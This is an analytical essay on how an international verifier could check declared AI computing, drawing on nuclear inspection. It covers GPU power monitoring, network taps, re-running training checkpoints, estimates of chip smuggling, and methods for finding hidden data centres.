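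That approach requires the verifier to anticipate the disguises. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, instead recorded one H200 while it did only permitted work, either idling or running a finished model, and had a program flag anything that looked different. It flagged at least 99.9 per cent of the five-second stretches that contained training, including training hidden in five different ways. In a continuous test it caught all 188 hidden episodes, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

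This result is strong, but it comes from a single chip running a small model, and the operator did not adapt to the detector. Kimpson also showed how to defeat the detector. It needs a reference recording made on the operator's own chip, and the operator could secretly train a model during the recording. Adding 90 seconds of training to about 28 minutes of the reference made the detector miss every stretch of one hidden run. The detector still caught undisguised training and raised no alarms on permitted work, so a routine test would not have exposed the fault. If the regional accountant supervised the recording, the verifier would depend on the accountant despite owning the meter. The recording serves the same purpose as the reference standard for a plutonium instrument, so the verifier needs to control it too.

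A power meter for a whole building would be easier to install than one for every chip. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, looked for the rhythm of large training runs in a data centre's power use. In these runs, thousands of chips compute together and then pause to exchange results about once a second. In simulations, the method detected at least 96 per cent of undisguised runs, with false alarms 1 per cent of the time. The best disguise they tried hid training in 73 per cent of five-minute observations, but over a full day the method caught at least 87 per cent of such runs. In small experiments, training a model equally well with the disguise took roughly two to nearly four times the computing. Nobody has yet tried the method on a real data centre.

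Detecting training is most useful at a site that has declared none. At a site that has declared a training run, the verifier needs to know whether the chips did more than the operator reported, and a power meter is much worse at that. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026), the same three researchers derived a limit on the hidden work that even a perfect meter could miss:

hidden operations ≤ [(r₁ − r₀) × D + S] ÷ c

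Here D is the number of declared operations, r₁ and r₀ are the highest and lowest plausible energy use per declared operation, S is the uncertainty about the energy used by overheads such as cooling, and c is the lowest energy use per hidden operation. For example, ignoring overheads, suppose an operator declares 50 units of work on a machine that could do 100. If each declared unit could plausibly use between 1 and 1.5 units of energy, an operator who uses only 1 has 25 units of energy to spare. If each hidden unit of work needs 0.5 units of energy, that is enough for 50 of them, or half the machine's capacity. The hidden work must also fit into the time that the declared work leaves free.

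With measurements from A100 chips, Kimpson and colleagues put the limit on hidden work at 1.16 times the machine's capacity in the worst case. The limit can exceed 1 because hidden work may use a simpler number format that the chip handles faster. A schedule designed to match the expected energy use hid work equal to at least 0.41 times capacity. When they gave the verifier further powers, such as re-running the declared work under the conditions it had observed, the limit fell to 0.059 at best. In a cluster of 100,000 chips, that still equals the work of 5,900 chips, and Baker and colleagues regard a few thousand chips running for several months as large-scale computing.

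### Network taps

A hidden training run is of little use if nobody can get the result out of the data centre. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes tapping every cable that connects a data centre to the outside world. A device on the cable computes a hash of each message and sends only the hash to the verifier, while the operator stores the message. Later the verifier picks hashes at random, and the operator must deliver the matching messages to a secure facility. Staff there re-run the declared job to see whether it would have produced them. If an operator has misreported one record in a thousand, 3,200 challenges have a 96 per cent chance of catching at least one misreported record.

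The design uses optical splitters to let each side see what the other side's components send, so neither has to rely on a processor that the other might have rigged. The device also rewrites unused parts of each message, where an operator could otherwise hide information. Hashes go straight to the verifier, so the regional accountant could receive a copy without being able to suppress any of them.

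The tap system is still only a design, though Cankaya and colleagues think a small team could build a demonstration in a few months. It also requires someone to guard the building against untapped connections. A hidden job could still run inside, since the taps cover only the data that enters and leaves. Taps between servers would reveal more, but at 100 gigabytes a second, one tap would fill a one-terabyte drive in ten seconds, so the verifier would have to keep only samples. Tapping the links between individual chips would require redesigning some of the most advanced hardware in the machine.

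### Re-running part of a training run

Developers save copies of a model, called checkpoints, at intervals during training. A verifier can pick two neighbouring checkpoints at random, load the earlier one onto computers it trusts, repeat the declared training between them and see whether the result matches the later one. Small differences are normal because chips do not always round numbers in the same way.

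Suppose a run has 1,000 such segments and the verifier repeats 30. If the operator has falsified a tenth of the 1,000, the verifier has about a 96 per cent chance of catching at least one. The work is manageable, since repeating 3 per cent of the 10-million-chip-hour run described earlier would take 1,000 trusted chips about 12 days.

A careful operator would falsify much less. It could join the first half of one training run to the second half of another, leaving a single false segment that 30 checks would find only 3 per cent of the time. Baker and colleagues therefore want every segment to undergo tests that take little compute, such as whether the model changed abruptly or whether it has memorised the data it was just trained on. The verifier could also require a random starting point and a random order of data, so that the operator cannot arrange them to produce a chosen result. Researchers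 have done only limited testing of some of these defences, and new tricks may defeat them.

Re-running a declared run is the closest thing in computing to sending a sample to a second laboratory. The verifier needs only the original declaration from the accountant. It would be better not to need even that, which is possible if the operator sent the verifier hashes of the checkpoints during the run. Re-running can confirm only that the declared run happened as described, not that the same chips did nothing else, so the verifier would still need meters or taps.

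It also requires the operator to hand over everything. Baker and colleagues propose doing the work on a cluster that the verifier runs inside a perimeter the operator controls, so that the operator can check that little more than a verdict leaves it. Nobody has built such a cluster for this purpose.

### Which nuclear conditions a verifier could meet

For chip counts, a verifier could already meet most of the conditions for relying on shared evidence. It could draw the random sample itself, read the serial numbers and ask manufacturers what they delivered. The accountant could keep the register and do most of the routine checks. The main obstacle is political, since states would have to let the inspectors in.

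Reports of how the chips are used would be harder to check independently. The verifier could own the meter, but it would also need control of the reference recording. It could re-run work on its own cluster, but the operator would want to limit what information came out. That limit would be a serious departure from the joint review of camera images in Europe, because a verifier that receives only "pass" or "fail" cannot follow up anything odd. Baker and colleagues consider letting human auditors see a limited amount of intermediate detail, or using AI auditors whose memory the two sides could wipe afterwards. Either would help, but the first reveals some secrets and the second depends on both sides trusting the AI.

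An outside body could interview data center and AI company staff, which needs no new hardware. Baker and colleagues suggest that operators send staff to the verifier's office at regular intervals, so that an employee with something to report does not stand out. Staff could read their employer's declarations and say whether these matched what they knew. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, and a project that large would be hard to keep secret. However, a government could restrict a secret project to a few loyal people, and AI may reduce the number needed.

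### Whether nuclear inspection is the right model

One can reasonably argue that computing is too different for nuclear inspection to guide the design at all. Plutonium lasts, so an inspector who overlooks a can in March can still check in June whether it is there. An hour of computing leaves only the records somebody kept, and a verifier that was not measuring at the time cannot go back and measure it. Cankaya and colleagues add that computing power has far more ordinary uses than fissile material. The same chip can be used to answer customers' questions in the morning and train a forbidden model in the afternoon without leaving its rack.

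Any computing threshold for AI would also soon need revising, because developers need less and less computing to reach a given level of ability, whereas the IAEA can keep using 8 kg as its benchmark for plutonium. Checking a full record of a training run also carries a risk that weighing a can of plutonium does not, because the record includes the model itself, which a thief could copy.

These are good reasons not to borrow the nuclear measurements, thresholds or timetables. They are much weaker reasons to reject the rules about who controls the evidence, which apply to chips as much as to cans of plutonium. Baker and colleagues adapted an IAEA framework to work out what a verifier of AI would have to establish.

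A complete count of chips is less reassuring than a complete count of plutonium, and the comparison does the most harm if it obscures this. Counting chips in their racks doesn't show what they are being used for, whereas accounting for all the plutonium in a store shows that none of it is in a bomb. Iraq's IRT-5000 reactor is a better nuclear parallel, because a correct count of its declared fuel did not reveal the secret irradiation. A cluster of AI chips can also be misused while every item is accounted for, so the verifier would need instruments that keep working between its inspectors' visits.

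## Why accurate records cannot rule out undeclared computing power

A regional register could describe every chip in 50 data centres correctly and omit a fifty-first. Checks on the declared chips would all succeed, as the IAEA's checks on Iraq's declared fuel did while Iraq was building its secret enrichment plant at Tarmiya. Baker and colleagues therefore treat the search for hidden data centres as a separate task from accounting for what known ones do. An international verifier would need evidence for that search that did not come from the regional compute accountant.

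### How chips stay off a register

A register could omit some chips from the start because manufacturers sold them before it existed. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, suggest a census of existing chips based on chipmakers' records and any registers that governments already have. They doubt that the census could cover every chip, partly because governments might press companies to falsify their records.

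Newer chips can disappear between the seller and the declared buyer. In December 2026 American prosecutors widened the Super Micro smuggling case, according to The Korea Times' *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China* (2026). They accused a Chinese national of using his companies to hide that server orders were for customers in China and for Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore. C4ADS (2026), a Washington non-profit that investigates illicit trade, found 50 shipments of restricted NVIDIA chips that went through Vietnam, India or Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. It also found that Chinese universities and institutes bought restricted chips as part of larger contracts, through companies without the usual credentials.

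An operator could also spread chips over many small sites. Developers usually train a large model in one building because the chips exchange results constantly. In distributed training, each of many small clusters trains its own copy of the model and exchanges updates with the others only occasionally. Parshall (2026) calculates in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* that 131 sites with 16 H100s each could complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations within two years. Under the draft treaty *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a cluster of about 16 H100s could go unregistered. The treaty would count sites that work together as a single cluster, but a seller of 16 chips cannot tell what the buyer will connect them to.

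Finally, a developer can use chips in another jurisdiction. Fortune (2025) summarised a Wall Street Journal report that Chinese engineers had flown to Malaysia in March 2025 with hard drives full of data, planning to build AI models on NVIDIA chips there and take the models home. Even a perfect register of chips in China could have missed this. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* puts the computing power available to China at about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, meaning the number of H100 chips that would provide the same speed. Most of this comes from Chinese-made chips and chips abroad that Chinese customers use remotely.

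### How many chips smugglers have moved

*Diversion and resale* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, gives the most detailed estimate of smuggling. Its median estimate is that 660,000 H100-equivalents had been smuggled to China by the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median is about 3 per cent of the world's stock of AI computing power and a third of China's.

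Epoch AI reached the figure in two ways and blended the results. It first added up allegations from indictments and press investigations, which came to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents. It discounted these for false or exaggerated claims, then scaled them up to account for undetected smuggling. Its central assumption is that journalists and the authorities detect a quarter of all diversion, which means three undetected chips for every detected one. The plausible range runs from 10 to 80 per cent, and at 10 per cent there would be nine. This method gave a median of 530,000. The second method multiplied the number of resellers in China by the volume each might handle and gave 700,000.

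| Estimate | Period | Median | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | about 140,000 chips | 10,000 to several hundred thousand |
| ChinaTalk | 2024–25 | 452,000 H100-equivalents | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | To the end of 2025 | 660,000 H100-equivalents | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

The first row comes from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025), which extrapolated from known cases. The three estimates are not independent, despite their apparent agreement, because ChinaTalk's analyst projected the CNAS figure forward and Epoch AI modelled its count of resellers on the CNAS method. An error in the original CNAS assumptions could therefore affect all three.

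Two alleged cases, Super Micro and Megaspeed, account for about 250,000 of the 282,000 H100-equivalents in Epoch AI's table of diversions. No court has yet established the figure for either case, so the range is more informative than the median.

These figures don't measure what a regional register would miss. Smugglers are evading American export controls, but selling the chips inside China is legal, so a Chinese accountant might know about many of them. Still, even the low estimate of 290,000 shows that large numbers of chips can leave the supply chain even though the manufacturer and the American government both want to stop them.

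### Where else a verifier could look

The verifier could draw on six kinds of outside evidence, which differ in what they can reveal and in whose help they require.

| Evidence | Smallest site it could reveal | Whose help it requires | How a state could evade it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makers' production and sales records | Any number of chips, but not where they are | Chipmakers and their governments | Use old stock, front companies or its own factories |
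| Customs data | Large flows of chips, but not sites | Trading partners | Mislabel or split shipments |
| Electricity data | About 16 chips on their own meter | Power companies | Hide behind a larger user or generate its own power |
| Satellite images | About 10,000 chips | Nobody in the region | Build underground or inside a factory |
| Whistleblowers | No fixed limit; more staff means more risk of a leak | Employees | Use few, loyal people |
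| National intelligence | Not publicly known | Governments willing to share | Counter-intelligence |

Customs data are useful because two countries record the same trade. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. At the average price per chip in the Super Micro allegations, the $3.2 billion difference would buy about 100,000 chips. Epoch AI says only that the pattern is consistent with smuggling, since customs offices can also value or classify the same goods differently. The 50 shipments C4ADS identified were worth $13.4 million, because it counted only chips named in the documents. Customs data would show even less about trade inside a region without internal customs borders, such as the EU.

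Electricity data could reveal much smaller sites. Parshall calculates that 16 H100s and their cooling would draw about 26 kW day and night, as much as 20 American homes. Few businesses have such a constant load. Among measured buildings that averaged more than 50 kW, only 0.8 per cent did. There is a good precedent in British Columbia, where the power company BC Hydro searched for cannabis growers who were stealing electricity by comparing the power entering parts of its grid with the total on customers' meters. Parshall estimates that each grower used 20 to 40 kW. BC Hydro eventually cut the thefts by more than 80 per cent.

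An operator could respond by hiding the chips behind the meter of a larger business. Parshall counts about 235,000 American sites that use at least five times as much power as a 16-chip cluster. If inspectors visit n of them at random and always recognise a hidden cluster, their chance of finding at least one of k clusters is approximately

1 − (1 − n/235,000)ᵏ

Inspectors would need to make about 5,300 visits over two years to have a 95 per cent chance of catching the 131-site run. A run a tenth as large would need only 13 sites, and inspectors would have to make about 48,000 visits to have the same chance of catching it. For comparison, American workplace safety inspectors make about 30,000 visits a year. Splitting a run of a given size across more sites doesn't necessarily protect the operator, since each extra site is another chance to be caught.

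These results depend on meters that the inspectors can trust, and Parshall leaves out power generated off the grid. Both choices are reasonable when a government is looking for a private company's chips, but much less so when an international verifier suspects the government itself, which may own the power company or be able to give it orders. The method therefore suits a regional accountant checking companies better than a verifier checking the region.

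Inspectors can use satellites to look for data centres without permission, and large ones stand out because of their cooling equipment. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, a program that classified satellite images recognised every data centre in its sample above 10 MW (roughly 10,000 H100s) but missed all four below that size. The cooling units for 1,000 chips look like those on a hospital or hotel, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre container.

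The 10 MW figure rests on one open study, and searching a whole country is harder than classifying images of chosen buildings. Epoch AI's catalogue of large data centres covers only about 15 per cent of the world's AI chips, and Epoch AI acknowledged that it might miss sites under 100 MW, according to 404 Media. Intelligence agencies can probably find more, but a state trying to hide a site can also do more to conceal it than the ordinary companies in these studies. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody could fully rule out a deliberately hidden site with 10,000 or even 100,000 H100s.

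Thermal images would not reliably reveal computing power missing from the records. Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026), in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, examined an extreme case, a cluster of 100,000 H100s on the seabed. It would give off 150 to 200 MW of heat, yet they think a thermal camera would probably miss it except in shallow, calm water. Construction would be easier to detect, because only about 60 ships lay submarine cables and their transponders make them trackable. Repairs would also be a problem for the operator, since unexpected faults interrupted Meta's training of a model on 16,384 H100s 419 times in 54 days. Teague and colleagues consider an underground site or a disguised factory more likely.

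Whistleblowers could reveal a site of any size, but small sites need few staff. Parshall estimates that each 16-chip cluster needs about one repair visit a year, so one or two technicians might maintain all 131 clusters. Electricians and the hosts' own staff could also notice the clusters. National intelligence agencies may find sites without a state's consent, but other governments cannot easily check their findings, and each agency's government chooses what to share.

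### Balancing production against the registers

Makers' records allow a more systematic test. The verifier could draw up a balance for a region much as inspectors do for plutonium:

unexplained chips = S + P + I − E − D − R

Because chips can be counted, the number now on the register should equal the number in the region when registration began, plus those made there or imported since, minus those exported or destroyed. If any are missing, serial numbers would also let the verifier identify them and ask their last recorded owner about them, which nobody can do with plutonium powder.

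Epoch AI cites a press report that the company Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 GPUs since 2023, while NVIDIA had catalogued the equivalent of about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The difference of about 50,000 justifies an investigation but doesn't show where the chips went, and Epoch AI accepts that none of them may have reached China.

Suppose a region with no chip factories declares 500,000 chips on the first day. It then imports a million, exports 150,000 and destroys 30,000. The register should list 1,320,000 chips. If it lists 1,290,000, 30,000 are unexplained, which is enough for three sites of the size that satellites can find.

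Now suppose the region actually had 600,000 chips on the first day and hid 100,000 of them. The verifier still calculates 30,000. The hidden chips are missing from both S and R, so they cancel out every year, however well the verifier tracks new sales. The balance can detect losses after registration begins, but it can't reveal an older stockpile unless the verifier has its own figure for S.

Outsiders do not know the starting stock of AI chips well. Epoch AI estimates NVIDIA's output by dividing its revenue by estimated prices, then compares the result with NVIDIA's statement that it had shipped 7 million GPUs of its two main recent generations by October 2025. Ownership is harder to estimate. In April 2026 Epoch AI (2026) corrected a bookkeeping error that had inflated its world total by about a million H100-equivalents, or 5 per cent, which was more than its median estimate of all the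 computing power smuggled to China.

A verifier with access to chip makers' sales ledgers should do much better, though a ledger may show only a sale to a server company or a reseller. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million chips to the companies that owned them. They expect further work could trace much of the rest, leaving about a million unaccounted for.

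States and owners can falsify the other terms too. A state with its own factories could under-report production and leave those chips off the register. An owner could report chips as scrapped and go on using them, so the verifier should watch the chips being destroyed or examine the remains.

### Easier and harder than finding a nuclear plant

Nobody has established an equivalent of environmental sampling for computation. A finished model is some evidence of the computation that produced it, but its owner can keep it secret. A verifier that inspected an empty data hall might learn that it had once held servers without learning what they had computed.

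The supply of AI chips is easier to watch than the supply of uranium, which is far more widely available. Iraq obtained hundreds of tonnes of uranium without telling the IAEA. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost all the most advanced processors, three companies make the high-bandwidth memory they need, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the lithography machines. Koopmanschap and Barten think that a secret factory could not currently produce leading AI chips. China's own chip industry makes supply harder to watch, but Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4 per cent as much AI computing power as NVIDIA in 2026.

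Chips go out of date, but an agreement that slowed progress would keep hidden stockpiles useful for longer. Parshall uses a rule that the longest training run worth starting is one year divided by the combined growth rate of hardware, methods and spending. At today's rates that is about four and a half months, since a developer who started later with better chips and methods would overtake a longer run. Under an agreement that slowed progress, it would be about two years.

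### The optimists and the sceptics

Scher and Thiergart are hopeful that governments could soon verify many AI agreements if they had the political will and granted enough access. They accept that secret data centres may be hard to find and that clusters of perhaps 5,000 chips each could train a large model together, so they would track chips from the factory instead of relying on a search. Baker and colleagues are also optimistic, if engineers make substantial progress on monitoring technology. Parshall calls the search for small sites tractable, though imperfect.

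Koopmanschap and Barten divide verification into controlling known chips, tracking new ones and finding hidden ones. They argue that the third task will fail first as dangerous models come to need less computing power. A verifier that could not find hidden chips would monitor only those that states chose to declare. Aarne and Petrie likewise think it would be very difficult to prove that a government had no secret data centres.

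The two sides disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Koopmanschap and Barten also think close control of the supply chain could keep new chips under monitoring today, leaving the verifier to search only for chips that existed when the agreement began. The optimists' case is strong for chips made after that date and for very large sites, but weak for a few thousand older chips that a government wants to hide. How much this weakness matters depends on what a few thousand chips can do, which increases as training methods improve. Delay also makes the verifier's task harder, because every chip sold before registration begins adds to the starting stock.

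### The access a verifier would need

To reach its own conclusion about completeness, the verifier would first need production and sales records directly from chipmakers. These records would have to include serial numbers and go back several years before the agreement. Most of these companies would be outside the region, so their home governments would have to join the arrangement. The verifier would also need to inspect the factories, including any in the region. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* adds a chain of custody that would record who held each chip after it left the factory.

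The verifier should get customs and electricity data directly from the offices and companies that collect them, rather than rely on the accountant's summaries. If it doubted a power company's data, it would need permission to install its own meters on the grid. It could buy satellite images without permission. It would also need a confidential channel for whistleblowers and analysts to assess tips from governments, which the IAEA's Board refused to fund in the early 1990s.

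Information of this kind only helps inspectors decide where to look. According to the draft treaty, inspecting a building with unusually high power use should be straightforward, but this is true only if the state lets the inspectors in. A verifier of AI chips would need stronger rights than the IAEA has for special inspections in the EU, including the right to enter undeclared sites within a day or two, without the accountant's consent and without revealing who had tipped it off. Someone could move a small cluster in a van, so a right that took weeks to exercise would be of little use.

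Some visits should also be random, since the IAEA has rarely used its right to inspect on suspicion. The 5,300 visits in Parshall's example would take inspectors into factories, offices and cold stores that mostly had no connection with AI, and few governments would let a foreign body do that. The accountant's staff could make most of the visits if the verifier chose the addresses and joined some of the visits without notice.

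To detect remote use of computing power, the verifier would need cloud companies in other regions to identify customers who rent large amounts of it. No regional accountant could supply this information, because the chips would be outside its territory.

If a region refused any of these rights, the verifier could still check the register, but it would have to limit its published conclusion to the declared chips, as the IAEA does for states where it cannot draw the broader conclusion.
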